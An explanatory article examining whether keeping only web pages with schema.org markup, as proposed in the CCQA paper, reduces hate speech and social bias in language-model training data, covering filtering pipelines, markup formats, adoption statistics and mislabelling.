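# Does restricting web training data to curated pages reduce hate speech and bias?

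## What are web training data, schema.org markup, hate speech and bias?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write from huge amounts of text, much of it copied from the web. Some of that text is hate speech, which attacks people for their ethnicity, religion or sex, and some is biased, describing people in prejudiced ways. Developers can try to avoid such text by keeping only pages that show a sign of curation, meaning that someone selected or edited the text before publication. In *CCQA*, a paper on a dataset of web questions and answers, Huber, Aghajanyan and colleagues (2021) proposed schema.org markup, a set of machine-readable labels in a page's code, as one such sign.

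### From web page to training text

Pre-training is the stage in which a language model first learns from a large body of text, before its developers train it further on instructions or on people's preferences between answers. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In most current models, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. Over hundreds of billions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and the associations in the text. This procedure trains the model to predict slurs in the same way as any other words. If a nationality often appears near words for crime, a model that predicts the text well will reproduce that association.

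Web training data usually comes from Common Crawl, a public web archive that a small American non-profit of the same name has collected since 2008. The Mozilla Foundation (2024) reviewed 47 text-generating models published between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 had used a filtered version of it. The true number may be higher, because some developers disclosed too little to tell. Openly published training datasets still consist mainly of processed Common Crawl text, according to *GneissWeb* (2025), a paper on one such dataset from IBM.

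Before a model learns from a web page, Common Crawl's software, called a crawler, first fetches the page and stores its code. Common Crawl says its November 2026 crawl holds 2.2 billion pages, which is only a sample of the web. The crawler favours sites with a high "harmonic centrality" and archives more of their pages. This score rises with the number of other sites that link to a site, directly or through a short chain of links. Stefan Baack's *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (2024) adds that English predominates and that some large sites, including Facebook and the *New York Times*, block the crawler. Any later filter for curated pages therefore starts from a collection that already leans towards well-linked, English-language sites.

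Next, a program extracts plain text from the pages by removing the code that controls layout, menus and scripts. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists compressed sizes of 84.78 tebibytes for the raw page files and 5.84 tebibytes for the extracted text (a tebibyte is about 1.1 trillion bytes). The schema.org labels are removed along with the code, so a developer who wants to select pages by their markup needs the raw files.

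Developers then filter the text, usually keeping one language or a few and applying simple rules to remove debris such as menus and error messages. Many use a blocklist, a list of words or sites that trigger a text's removal. Others train a quality filter, a classifier that keeps pages resembling text the developers judged to be good, such as Wikipedia articles. Unlike a quality filter, a toxicity filter checks for harm. It is a classifier that removes text it scores as toxic.

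C4 (the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus), a widely used dataset from Google, shows how much such filtering discards. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared it with its source, the April 2019 crawl, whose English pages contained 1.1 billion documents and 1.4 trillion tokens. Among other things, C4's filters removed lines that did not end in a punctuation mark or had fewer than three words, documents with fewer than five sentences, and every document containing a word from a blocklist of "bad" words. About 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens remained, a third of the documents and a ninth of the tokens. Most of these rules concern tidiness, so a fluent, well-punctuated racist essay would pass them all if it avoided the listed words.

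Deduplication removes repeated pages or passages, and the remaining text is used for pre-training. The order of the steps varies between developers, and most skip part of the work by using a filtered version that someone else has published.

### Why Common Crawl leaves hate speech in

Common Crawl deliberately leaves hate speech in its archive. The Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024) explains that the organisation wants the archive to be useful to researchers, including those who study hate speech. Someone measuring how common hateful pages are in a given country, for example, needs those pages in the sample. In a mid-2023 interview with Baack, Common Crawl's director said that "it's sort of up to the downstream user to do content classification". Spam is the one exception, largely because networks of linked junk pages can trap the crawler, which staff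 then free manually.

Common Crawl has since made selection easier by introducing labels for quality and for topics such as medicine and education, which users can apply or ignore (*Announcing GneissWeb Annotations*, 2025). Its executive director, Skrenta, wrote in *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) that the dataset should be representative of the open web. An archive without the web's hateful pages would be less representative.

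This policy makes sense for an archive, but it leaves the decision to whoever builds the training data, and the usual filters have not solved the problem. Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, found hate speech and sexually explicit text in Common Crawl even after filtering. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, describe hate speech and biased narratives as frequent in web datasets, including C4 and the newer FineWeb, which are both already filtered. This is why a sign that would identify better pages from the start is appealing.

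### What schema.org markup is

The ordinary code of a web page controls how a browser displays text but carries little information about what the text means. *Getting started with schema.org using Microdata*, the project's guide, gives the example of a heading that reads "Avatar". A browser can show it in large type, but a search engine cannot tell from the code whether the word refers to the film or a type of profile picture.

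Google, Bing and Yahoo launched schema.org on 2 June 2011, and the Russian search engine Yandex joined later. It is a shared vocabulary for marking up web pages, with types such as Recipe, Product, Event and Person, each with its own properties. Before that, search engines recommended different vocabularies, and most site owners were confused and added no markup, according to *Schema.org*, a history of the project in *Communications of the ACM*. The shared vocabulary let site owners mark up their pages once. It could also give them a better-looking search result, such as the one in Google's announcement, which showed a picture, reviews and a cooking time (Google, 2011). Schema.org was meant to help search engines interpret pages and help sites stand out, not to screen pages for hostile or prejudiced content.

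Site owners can write the labels in several formats. Microdata, the format that schema.org promoted at its launch, attaches them to the visible parts of the page. The invented page below has one question and one answer and follows the pattern in Google's *FAQ (FAQPage, Question, Answer) structured data*. Its type names are shortened from the full web addresses that a real page would use.

```html
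<div itemscope itemtype="schema.org/Question">
  <h2 itemprop="name">How often should I water a cactus?</h2>
  <div itemprop="acceptedAnswer" itemscope
       itemtype="schema.org/Answer">
    <p itemprop="text">Every two weeks in summer.</p>
  </div>
</div>
```

The word `itemscope` announces that everything inside the element concerns one item, `itemtype` gives the kind of item, and `itemprop` names a property of it, such as the text of the answer. JSON-LD, which schema.org endorsed later, puts the same information in a separate block that visitors never see:

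```html
<script type="application/ld+json">
{
  "@context": "schema.org",
  "@type": "Question",
  "name": "How often should I water a cactus?",
  "acceptedAnswer": {
    "@type": "Answer",
    "text": "Every two weeks in summer."
  }
}
</script>
```

In the second version, the question and answer also appear in the visible part of the page, without labels. A program that looks for labels only on visible elements would find none, so whether a filter keeps a page can depend on the markup format.

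Neither version records whether an editor checked the advice about the cactus. If the answer had been an insult aimed at immigrants, the labels around it would have been the same. Any link between markup and decent content must therefore come from the kind of people who add markup.

### Hate speech, toxicity and social bias

Hate speech is text that attacks or demeans people because of a group they belong to. If there were a people called the Tavians, "Tavians are vermin, and we should drive them out of town" would be hate speech.

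Most automatic detectors score toxicity, a broader category than hate speech that includes rude, abusive, sexual and hateful text. "Shut up, you brainless idiot" is toxic, but it isn't hate speech because it attacks one person and not a group. A high toxicity score is therefore weak evidence of hate speech, and removing much of the swearing from a collection can leave the amount of hate speech unchanged.

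Social bias means systematic differences in how text describes groups or in what it associates them with. Text can be biased without using rude words, as in "Our Tavian bookkeeper was delightful company and, for a Tavian, remarkably honest." The sentence is polite and meant as praise, but it makes sense only if the reader accepts that Tavians are usually dishonest. An edited magazine could print it, and a detector that searches for abuse would probably miss it.

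Bias often shows only in word counts across many passages, with no single sentence at fault. Dodge and colleagues counted the positive and negative words that shared a paragraph with "Jewish" or "Arab" in C4. Of these words, 73.2% were positive near "Jewish", compared with 65.7% near "Arab". The count cannot separate prejudice from, for example, sober reporting on wars in Arab countries, which would also bring in negative words. The distinction hardly matters in pre-training, because a model learns from the association whatever the writers intended.

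Both of these examples concern portrayal, or what a text conveys about a group. Under-representation is a different problem, in which a group's people, topics or ways of writing appear less often than in some stated reference population. A collection could contain almost nothing by Nigerians but no unkind word about them, or it could contain many texts about them that are mostly contemptuous. A filter may well reduce one problem and worsen the other, for example by removing insults along with the forums where members of the insulted group write.

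"Too little" is meaningful only relative to a stated reference population. Dodge and colleagues used the number of English speakers. They located the servers behind 175,000 randomly chosen C4 pages and found that 51.3% of the pages were hosted in the United States. India, which has the second-largest English-speaking population by their ranking, had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria had 0.03%.

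### Markup as a proxy

Those last figures use server location as a proxy for where writers live, meaning an easily observed feature that stands in for the one of interest. The paper acknowledges that this is a problem. A newspaper in Lagos may rent space in a data centre in Virginia, in which case its articles count as American.

A developer who uses schema.org markup to avoid harmful text assumes that markup indicates a curated page and that curated pages contain less hate speech or bias. If either assumption is wrong, the filter can keep harmful pages that have markup, such as a forum thread with a hateful answer, and drop harmless pages that lack it, such as a retired teacher's carefully written local history site.

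A hypothetical example shows how the two errors interact. In a set of a million pages, 10,000 are hateful, so the prevalence of hate speech (the share of pages that are hateful) is 1%. If 20% of the harmless pages carry markup but only 5% of the hateful ones do, the filter keeps 198,000 harmless pages and 500 hateful ones. The prevalence falls to about 0.25%, but the filter discards 792,000 harmless pages. If 20% of both kinds carry markup, the filter keeps 198,000 harmless pages and 2,000 hateful ones. The developer loses four-fifths of the data, and the prevalence stays at 1%.

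In general, if *p* is the prevalence before filtering, *h* the share of hateful pages that the filter keeps and *c* the share of harmless pages that it keeps, the prevalence afterwards is

*ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*c*).

If the collection contains both hateful and other pages, the share of hateful pages among those with markup is lower than *p* only when hateful pages carry markup less often than other pages do (*h* < *c*). This condition can fail even if most marked-up pages are harmless, since most pages without markup may be harmless too.

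Even then, the calculation covers only harms attributable to particular pages. The gap between "Jewish" and "Arab" in C4 is spread across a very large number of paragraphs, any one of which may be unobjectionable, so a filter could remove every hateful page and leave the gap intact.

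## How does a schema.org filter work, and why was it expected to help?

Huber and colleagues, who worked at Facebook (now Meta) and the University of British Columbia, wanted a large collection of questions that real people had asked and answered, mainly to train systems that can answer questions on any subject. They used schema.org's question type to find them. The resulting dataset, CCQA (Common Crawl Question Answering), contains about 130 million question-answer pairs from 13 Common Crawl snapshots taken between May 2020 and May 2021. Only 55 million are unique, because the same page can appear in several snapshots and different pages can contain the same question.

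Extra training on CCQA helped language models answer questions from benchmarks whose examples they had not seen. The larger of two T5 models included the correct answer in 7.2% of its responses to TriviaQA, a quiz benchmark, up from 5.5%. The advantage mostly disappeared once the models also trained on a benchmark's own examples.

All of these models had already gone through ordinary pre-training on general web text (C4, for T5) before they were trained on CCQA. Even a thorough test of them for hateful output would therefore be weak evidence about a model trained only on marked-up pages.

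### From a web page to a question record

The paper gives its procedure as pseudocode, a simplified program meant for human readers. The invented plant shop page below shows what the procedure does. The type names again omit the start of the web address.

```html
<body>
  <nav>Home | Cacti | Pots | Basket</nav>
  <h1>Golden barrel cactus, 12 euros</h1>
  <div class="faq" itemscope itemtype="schema.org/Question">
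    <h2 class="big" itemprop="name">How often should I water a cactus?</h2>
    <div itemprop="acceptedAnswer" itemscope
         itemtype="schema.org/Answer">
      <p itemprop="text">Every two weeks in <span>summer</span>.</p>
    </div>
  </div>
  <div class="comments">Lovely plant, arrived in one piece.</div>
</body>
```

The program first searches the raw code for the string "schema.org/Question" and skips any page that lacks it. The shop's page has it, so the program parses the code into a tree. The body of the page is at the top, and the menu, heading, question and customer's comment branch off from it. The answer branches off from the question.

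The program then walks down the tree and checks the `itemtype` of each element until it reaches one labelled as a question. It keeps that element and everything inside it, and discards the menu, the price and the comment because they are outside it.

Cleaning starts with the innermost elements. An element with an `itemtype` or `itemprop` stays but loses its other attributes, such as `class="big"`, unless their names begin with "item", "content" or "date". An element with neither label, such as the `span` around "summer", disappears and leaves its text behind. Finally, the program converts what remains to JSON, a common format for structured data, and saves it:

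```json
{
  "Fasttext_language": "en",
  "Questions": [
    {
      "name_markup": "How often should I water a cactus?",
      "Answers": [
        {
          "text_markup": "Every two weeks in summer.",
          "status": "acceptedAnswer"
        }
      ]
    }
  ]
}
```

The first line holds the language, which a separate classifier detects. Real records also hold the page's address and, where the markup supplies them, authors' names, dates and votes. One record in the paper comes from a Catholic shop's page for a St Olga's cross medal. The only page text it includes is the question "How do I care for my sterling silver?" and some advice about soapy water.

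The procedure therefore selects passages as well as pages, so it can exclude hate speech either by skipping a hateful page or by keeping a page and cutting the hateful part. If the comment under the cactus had been a racist rant, the procedure would have dropped it, even though the shop had failed to moderate its comments. A rant inside the marked answer would have stayed. Apart from language detection, no step depends on what the words mean, and the researchers ran their experiments on the data without further filtering.

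### Pages that use JSON-LD

The printed procedure looks for `itemtype`, a Microdata attribute. A page that uses only JSON-LD can fail even the first test, which searches for the string "schema.org/Question". In the sample code in *Add structured data (JSON-LD) to HTML items from index fields*, a guide from the search software company Coveo, "schema.org" and "Question" are in separate fields, so the string never appears. Even if the string appeared elsewhere on such a page, the program would find no element with the right `itemtype`.

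Web Data Commons, a University of Mannheim project, extracts markup from Common Crawl every year. For October 2022, Brinkmann, Primpeli and Bizer (2023), in *The Web Data Commons Schema.org Data Set Series*, counted about 47 million schema.org questions on 200,000 sites, in Microdata and JSON-LD combined. Replying to a reader in *WebDataCommons releases 86.4 billion quads Microdata, Embedded JSON-LD, RDFa, and Microformat data*, Brinkmann (2023) gave figures for JSON-LD alone of 43.4 million questions on 187,921 sites. A program that read only Microdata would therefore have found roughly 3.6 million questions and missed more than nine in ten.

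It is unclear whether CCQA missed that many. It averages 10 million question-answer pairs per snapshot, or about 7 million questions at the paper's average of 1.41 answers each, which is twice the Microdata total for 2022. Microdata questions may have been more common in 2020, or the researchers' actual program may have read more than the printed pseudocode does. The pseudocode is certainly incomplete, because the saved records contain tags for bold text and links that its cleaning step would have removed.

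To build *MFAQ* (2021), a multilingual dataset of frequently asked questions, other researchers searched Common Crawl's raw files directly for JSON-LD blocks of the type FAQPage and collected 155 million question-answer pairs from 24 million pages.

The two formats may also attract different site owners. Google recommended JSON-LD in 2016, and since 2020 more sites have used it than Microdata. A filter for curated pages is meant to find attentive, well-staffed site owners, who are presumably the ones who follow such recommendations. A filter that keeps only pages with Microdata would drop them. A low rate of hate speech on pages that use one format would therefore be poor evidence about pages that use the other.

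The choice of schema.org type matters at least as much. In the October 2022 crawl, 47% of pages had structured markup of some kind, so a filter that accepted any markup would keep almost half of the crawl, including the text of menus. Only about 0.3% of pages had a JSON-LD question, which makes a filter for questions extremely selective, but the text it keeps is unusual.

### What the CCQA paper claims

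The CCQA paper uses markup first as a sign of quality, because adding it is extra work for a site's creators. The paper argues that labeled questions are therefore likely to interest the general public, and that few will be rhetorical or depend on missing context.

In their ethics statement, Huber and colleagues say they believe their data are less affected by hate speech and bias because schema.org markup is a good proxy for professionally curated websites. They leave computational tests of bias, such as word-association tests, to future work.

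The CCQA paper presents the expected reduction in hate speech and bias as a belief. It reports no hate speech rate or bias score for either CCQA or pages without markup. The authors read 400 question-answer pairs to check whether they made sense, not whether they were hateful.

The paper offers some evidence that pages with schema.org markup are curated. It reports that 77.9% of them declare a valid language, and takes this and similar figures to indicate that markup "highly correlates with carefully curated webpages". But it doesn't report how many unmarked pages declare their language, which is needed to show a correlation. A language declaration is also a weak sign of care, because a site's template can set it once for every page.

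This is acceptable in a paper about question answering, since the paper presents the claim as a belief and states which tests were missing. It would become a problem if a developer took the claim as a finding and chose training data based on it.

### From markup to better text in five steps

The ethics statement summarizes a longer argument. Adding markup takes effort, so a site that has it probably belongs to a professional publisher. Professional publishers edit what they publish, and edited text contains less hate speech and is less biased. The claims about hate speech and bias both depend on the claim about editing, but either could be true without the other.

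Adding Microdata by hand takes effort, because someone has to label each question and each answer, and visitors to the page won't notice the work. Brinkmann and colleagues report that the share of sites in Common Crawl with schema.org markup rose from 3.1% in 2013 to 37.9%, or more than 12 million sites, in 2022. It seems unlikely that all of these sites were labelled by hand. Coveo's guide contains a short script that takes questions and answers from a database and generates the markup, so marking up another thousand pages takes no extra work. To test whether markup is a sign of effort, a researcher could take a random sample of marked-up sites and count how many got their labels from a template or plug-in.

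**The effort of adding markup indicates a professional publisher.** Markup can give a site a more prominent search result, which matters most to organisations that depend on visitors for income, such as shops, hotels and newspapers. Brinkmann and colleagues found that the properties sites use most are largely those Google requires for these displays, which suggests that owners add markup for this reason. But spammers and propagandists also want visitors, and sites with a reason to add markup may still use the wrong labels. The same paper cites a study of a Google crawl in which 61% of the hosts that used the label for datasets did not describe datasets. To test directly whether markup indicates a professional publisher, reviewers could judge who runs each of a few hundred sites, some with markup and some without, without seeing the code.

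**Professional publishers edit.** This is plausible for a company's own answers. A hotel that tells guests whether breakfast is included has good reason to get it right, and because the text is short and stays up for years, a second reading takes little effort. But professionals also run sites where users write the text. Another of CCQA's sample records is a question about pricing financial options, asked by a user called "Bananach" and answered by one called "byouness". It comes from Stack Exchange, the forum network that is CCQA's largest source, where posts are moderated only after they appear. Since CCQA's records include authors' names where the markup gives them, a researcher could separate signed posts from unsigned company text, then ask a sample of sites who reads each kind before it goes online.

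Small doubts about these three steps add up. Suppose that four in five marked-up pages took real effort, that four in five of those came from professional publishers, and that four in five of those had an editor. Then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, of marked-up pages would meet all three conditions. The filter might still be useful if only 10% of unmarked pages had an editor, but it would be useless if 51% did. The argument depends on a difference between marked-up and unmarked pages, and the CCQA paper describes only the marked-up ones.

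**Edited text contains less hate speech.** Editors can delete slurs and calls for violence, and most publishers have to consider how customers, advertisers and lawyers would react. But editors enforce the standards of their own publication, and a well-funded racist magazine has editors and may also have good markup. Such publications may be rare enough to ignore, but someone would have to count them to find out. Researchers can test this by drawing random passages from pages with and without markup, in the same language and on similar subjects, and having people label them for hate speech without knowing which pages had markup.

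The same comparison would show whether the filter works even if the reasoning behind it were wrong, since marked-up pages could contain less hate speech for a reason unrelated to editors. The reason would still matter to a developer applying the filter to another type of markup, such as news articles, or to a later year's crawl, when even more sites will have markup.

**Edited text is less biased.** Many style guides tell writers to mention a person's ethnicity only where it is relevant, and a second reader may catch a stereotype that the writer missed. These checks help, but they apply to one text at a time. A newspaper could check every crime report for fairness and still print ten about one nationality for each one about another. An editor can also share the writer's assumptions and miss a stereotype like the one in the compliment to the Tavian bookkeeper. Testing this step requires comparing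 many edited and unedited passages on the same subjects, both for how they describe the same groups and for how often each group appears.

### Later datasets that use the effort argument

Dinzinger, Caspari and colleagues (2025) repeat the effort argument in *WebFAQ*, which describes a dataset of 96 million question-answer pairs in 75 languages, built from FAQPage markup. They took the markup from Web Data Commons, which extracts both Microdata and JSON-LD, so their collection does not depend on one format. Citing the CCQA paper, they argue that the extra effort of adding markup implies that site owners meant the pairs for public use, which makes the pairs more likely to be relevant, well formed and informative. They draw no conclusion about hate speech or bias, so they infer less from that effort than CCQA's ethics statement does.

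They filtered the data for tidiness and relevance. They removed boilerplate text, emojis, duplicates and badly formatted entries. For the part of the dataset meant for testing search systems, they also used a language model to score how similar two texts are in meaning. They treated two questions from the same site as near-duplicates if they scored above 0.7, and removed question-answer pairs that scored below 0.5. They chose these thresholds after inspecting 2,000 English samples, and left the factual accuracy of the answers outside the scope of the paper. A hateful answer could pass all of these filters, and might even score high if it stuck closely to the question.

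The "unintended bias" that the paper warns of is in its near-duplicate filter and has nothing to do with social groups. The filter treats "What is CBD?" and "What is CBDa?" as the same question, although they concern different substances.

For *WebFAQ 2.0*, the next version, Dinzinger, Topi and colleagues (2026) searched the raw code of Common Crawl pages for the term "FAQPage" and downloaded fresh copies of the matching pages. They collected 198 million question-answer pairs in more than 100 languages. Like the first paper, *WebFAQ 2.0* does not measure hate speech or social bias.

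Both versions are public, so an outsider could now make the measurement. This was harder with CCQA because, according to the first WebFAQ paper, its creators released the code for extracting the data but not the data itself. Dinzinger and colleagues knew of no later study by anyone else that had used CCQA.

Any measurement of hate speech in pages with schema.org markup should account for their topics. A classifier assigned 59% of the question-answer pairs in WebFAQ 2.0 to travel and hospitality and another 19% to products and commercial services. A second classifier, whose results the researchers call preliminary, put only 0.1% of the questions in the category "debate". A search for hate speech in this collection might well find almost none, but a hotel's answer about parking is unlikely to contain any, whether or not someone edits it. A fair comparison would be between hotel pages with the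 markup and hotel pages without it.

CCQA would be a more demanding test. In a sample of 1,000 of its pages, Huber and colleagues found that 21% fell under a web directory's "Society" heading. About three-quarters of those concerned social issues and nearly a fifth concerned religion. Unedited writers are more likely to turn hateful on these subjects, so an editor would have more to remove.

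## Does the markup identify professionally curated pages?

The effort argument holds only if markup is fairly unusual, because markup that most sites use cannot distinguish the careful ones. It was unusual in 2010, when the Web Data Commons project found structured data of any kind on only 5.7% of the pages it examined. By October 2024 the share was 51.25%, or 1.3 billion of 2.4 billion pages, according to Brinkmann (2025).

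The growth was uneven. The share rose from 38.9% in November 2017 (Primpeli, 2018) to 50% in September 2020 (Primpeli, 2021), fell to 47.4% in October 2021 (Primpeli, 2022) and 46.9% a year later (Brinkmann), and recovered to 50.6% in autumn 2023 (Brinkmann, 2024). Changes in the crawl may explain some of this. The November 2017 crawl, for example, went much deeper into blogspot.com and wordpress.com than the one Primpeli compared it with.

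The October 2024 release was apparently still the latest in April 2026, when Chris Bizer, one of the project's researchers, directed a reader to it in his reply to Sulaiman's *Request* (2026). The Web Almanac's *SEO* (2025), a chapter in a yearly study of how websites are built, gives a similar figure for 2025, with structured data on 50% of home pages.

Markup that appears on half of all web pages cannot single out a small group of them. If editors checked one page in ten, and all of those pages had markup, only about one in five marked-up pages would have been checked by an editor.

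### Any markup, schema.org markup and questions

These percentages cover several kinds of markup, of which schema.org is only one. The broadest counts include Open Graph tags, which set the title and picture shown when someone shares a link on social media. W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of structured data formats* (2026) includes these tags and shows that the share of sites without any structured data fell from 55.1% in January 2018 to 21.3% in April 2026. Web Data Commons counts fewer sites.

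| What counts as markup | Share of sites | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any structured data, including Open Graph | 78.7% | April 2026 | W3Techs |
| Any format that Web Data Commons reports | 44.1% | October 2024 | Brinkmann |
| Any schema.org markup | 37.9% | October 2022 | Brinkmann and colleagues |
| A schema.org question | about 0.6% | October 2022 | calculated from Brinkmann and colleagues |

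The rows are only roughly comparable because their samples and dates differ. The argument about half of all pages does not apply to question markup, which appears on too few sites. Whether filtering for question markup finds curated text depends on who uses it.

Google and the schema.org community began publishing monthly figures on the use of schema.org terms in June 2026 (*Announcing the Schema.org Usage Statistics Dataset*). The figures come from Google's own crawl. They combine all formats and give only a range for the number of domains that use each term, so a site with a million labelled pages counts once (*About Usage Statistics*).

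PPC Land's *Google and Schema.org finally show how the web uses structured data* (2026) gives the first results, for May 2026. Twelve types each appeared on more than 10 million domains, including WebPage, WebSite and BreadcrumbList, which labels the trail of links showing where a page sits within a site. Question, Answer and FAQPage each appeared on between one million and 10 million domains. That is at least five times the 200,000 sites with questions in the October 2022 crawl. Some of the difference may be real growth, but Google also indexes more of the web than Common Crawl does. Nobody can convert these ranges into percentages without the total number of domains.

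### How markup gets onto pages without an editor

Most people who write for websites never edit the code. They type into a content-management system such as WordPress, which puts the text into a template. Many site owners also install a search-engine optimisation plug-in to make their pages easier to find through search engines. If the template or plug-in contains schema.org labels, every page built with it has them, regardless of the text.

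PPC Land attributes the near-universal use of types such as WebSite and BreadcrumbList to this software, because these types describe a site's structure, not its subject matter. Yoast SEO, the optimisation plug-in Web Almanac detected most often, was on about 16% of home pages in 2025.

Two patterns in the data fit this explanation. Google intends the WebSite type for home pages, but it is also the third most common type on inner pages. Web Almanac suggests that content-management templates copy it there. The SearchAction type supported a search box that Google showed under some results until November 2024, yet it was still one of the two most common types on home pages in the 2025 survey. Site owners who had chosen each label deliberately would probably have removed some of the useless ones.

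In November 2017, 80% of the sites that used JSON-LD used it for search actions, which mark up a site's search box, while 25% used it to describe an organisation and only 4% to describe a person, according to Primpeli. A filter that accepted any JSON-LD would then have mostly found sites with a labelled search box.

An error in a template also appears on every page built from it. *Structured Data*, a chapter in an earlier edition of the Web Almanac, lists this problem among its caveats.

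Question markup requires more than a plug-in, because the site also has to supply the questions and answers. The owner of a small business may write them by hand, which takes some care, but larger sites can fill in a template. Hugging Face's *every prompt*, a dataset that contains FAQ markup from the web, includes a question about the weather around a named resort in Phuket. The answer describes the seasons in Phuket and would suit any hotel there. Another record has a question in Spanish about the official website of "Hits 80s", followed by an empty answer, which an editor who read the page would presumably have noticed.

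Forums can also label their threads automatically. When someone answers a programming question on Stack Exchange, the site's software puts the labels around the text, whether or not the writer took any care.

### Who writes the answers

Schema.org has different page types for answers that a site writes and answers that its users submit. Under Google's guidelines, sites should use FAQPage for a list of questions with one answer each, where visitors cannot add answers, such as a government agency's support page. They should use QAPage for a page with a single question that users can answer, such as a forum thread or a product support page where customers help each other.

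In November 2023 Google added support for DiscussionForumPosting, a markup type for forums. Google's *New in structured data* (2023) tells question-and-answer forums to use Q&A markup and other forums to use the new type. Forums that add it may appear in search features for "first-person perspectives". This markup is meant to identify text by ordinary users, which is nearly the opposite of what a filter assumes when it treats markup as a sign of professional curation.

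A developer could use this difference by keeping FAQPage and dropping the types meant for users' posts. The WebFAQ datasets start from FAQPage, so they should contain mostly text that sites wrote themselves, if owners chose the right type. CCQA accepts any element labelled as a question, which both FAQPage and QAPage contain. It saves only the question element and its contents, so it loses the page's type, which is on the outermost element in Google's Microdata example for FAQPage. A researcher would have to go back to the original page to find the type.

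Both kinds of answer appear among CCQA's largest sources. Stack Exchange is the largest, with 7.78% of the pages. The next largest are a domain listed as "hotels" (3.46%), the route planner ViaMichelin (2.51%), the French technology site CommentCaMarche (1.86%) and the holiday-rental site Vrbo (1.74%). The three travel sites together account for 7.71%, nearly as much as Stack Exchange.

All five are established businesses, so in one sense the markup did find professional websites. But users write Stack Exchange's text, while a hotel company is more likely to control its own FAQ, though it may generate much of it from a template. Huber and colleagues call both cases "professionally curated", but the argument about hate speech depends on which one applies.

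These five sources supply only about 17% of CCQA's pages, but the average number of answers gives a rough idea of the rest. Questions with at least one answer have 1.41 on average, so 0.41 of every 1.41 answers, or 29%, are second or later answers. An FAQ question should have exactly one answer, so some of the extra answers may come from site owners who ignored Google's guidelines. Users probably wrote most of the extra answers, along with the first answers to the same questions, in which case the share of user-written answers is higher than 29%.

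The figure is lower in the October 2022 crawl. Brinkmann and colleagues counted 52 million answers to 47 million questions, so at least about a tenth were second or later answers to the same question. One possible reason is that company FAQs grew faster than forums after CCQA's last snapshot in May 2021. Another is that CCQA's published procedure covers only Microdata, while the 2022 count also includes JSON-LD, where company FAQs may be more common.

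CCQA also includes answers that readers voted down and answers that almost nobody voted on. For one experiment, Huber and colleagues trained a system to find passages that answer a question. Where votes were available, they labelled an answer as good if it had at least two more upvotes than downvotes, and as bad otherwise. This was a sensible use of the votes, but the answers labelled as bad are still in the dataset.

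### Google's rule against hateful language

Google's content rules provide a better argument for the proxy than effort does, although Huber and colleagues do not make this argument. From 2019, Google could show a marked-up FAQ as a "rich result", a list of questions under the link to a page that searchers could expand to read the answers. Under Google's guidelines, a question or answer may not appear this way if it contains, among other things, obscene language, graphic violence, or hateful or harassing language.

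Such a rule could have influenced publishers, because their main reason for adding Microdata was better display, according to Meusel et al. (2015). A publisher who wanted the extra space in search results had a reason to keep the marked-up text clean, with or without an editor. Commercial sites could still get FAQ rich results when Common Crawl collected CCQA's pages, so if Google already applied the rule then, CCQA comes from the years when this incentive was strongest.

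The rule governed what Google displayed, though, not who could use the markup. A racist organisation could label the FAQ on its own site, and the rule could at most deny it a rich result. Common Crawl would still collect the labels and the text from the page's code. Even when Google penalises a page for misusing structured data, it ignores the markup but may still list the page in its search results.

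It is also unclear how many publishers the rule would have influenced. Hotels and tax offices have little reason to put slurs in an FAQ, even without the rule. Committed racists may value their message more than a larger search result. The incentive would matter mainly to publishers between these extremes, such as a site that published offensive jokes but depended on visitors from Google. The rule also did not address politely worded bias, such as an FAQ that advised travellers to watch their bags around members of one ethnic group.

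The incentive largely disappeared in August 2023, when Google restricted FAQ rich results to well-known, authoritative government and health sites (*Changes to HowTo and FAQ rich results*, 2023). Google told other site owners they could leave the markup in place, since unused structured data causes no problems for Search. PPC Land (2026) reported that Google stopped showing FAQ rich results altogether on 7 May 2026.

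Site owners kept using the markup after the first change. The Web Almanac's *Structured data* (2024) reports that FAQPage markup rose from 0.2% of desktop pages in 2022 to 0.6% in 2024, a period that includes the restriction. Some owners may have hoped for benefits from other search engines, and others may never have revisited their templates.

A newer motive for adding FAQ markup is to appear in AI-generated answers. Lily Ray, a search-optimisation specialist quoted by PPC Land, said in May 2026 that advice calling the markup critical for this purpose was "spreading like wildfire". Google has not confirmed that it helps. The old argument about rich results is therefore of little use to a developer filtering a crawl from 2026. Pages with FAQ markup may still be cleaner than others, but Google's display rule no longer gives their owners a reason to keep them clean.

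### Wrong labels and spam

Site owners also used FAQ markup to advertise. Google allowed links inside the answers, so a single search result could send visitors to several pages of the same site. Between 2019 and 2023, according to PPC Land, site owners added FAQ sections that did not address real questions, put the markup on promotional pages and used the links on a large scale. Google's guidelines prohibited advertising in FAQ markup, but many owners evidently did it anyway. They put effort into these pages to attract visitors, so that effort is little evidence that anyone had checked the answers.

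Researchers have studied wrong labels more closely for other types. In *Dataset or Not?*, Alrashed, Paparas and colleagues found that 61% of hosts with dataset labels do not describe datasets. Most of the team worked at Google, whose Dataset Search relies on those labels. They found the label on product pages, lottery results, currency conversion tables, lists of synonyms and, surprisingly often, pages explaining what a file extension is for.

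Alrashed and colleagues attribute the wrong labels to mistakes and search optimisation, without assuming bad intentions, and think the vagueness of the word "dataset" makes the problem worse. They also observed that almost every site used the label either correctly on all its pages or wrongly on all of them. Automatic markup would produce this pattern, because one decision about a template affects the whole site.

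To avoid relying on the dataset label alone, they gathered 223,000 pages that carried it, sorted them into real dataset pages and others, and trained a classifier on the pages' main terms and descriptions. At a setting where 95% of the pages it accepted were real dataset pages, the classifier found 96.7% of all the real ones. A developer who wanted curated text could similarly use markup to find candidate pages and then a classifier to judge their text.

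The 61% figure probably exaggerates the problem for questions, since a question is easier to recognise than a dataset. In the sample of 400 pairs that Huber and colleagues read, 96.5% of the questions were understandable and 82.25% of the pairs made sense together, so most question labels seem accurate. But an accurate label shows only that the text is a question with an answer, which is as true of a forum thread as of an edited FAQ.

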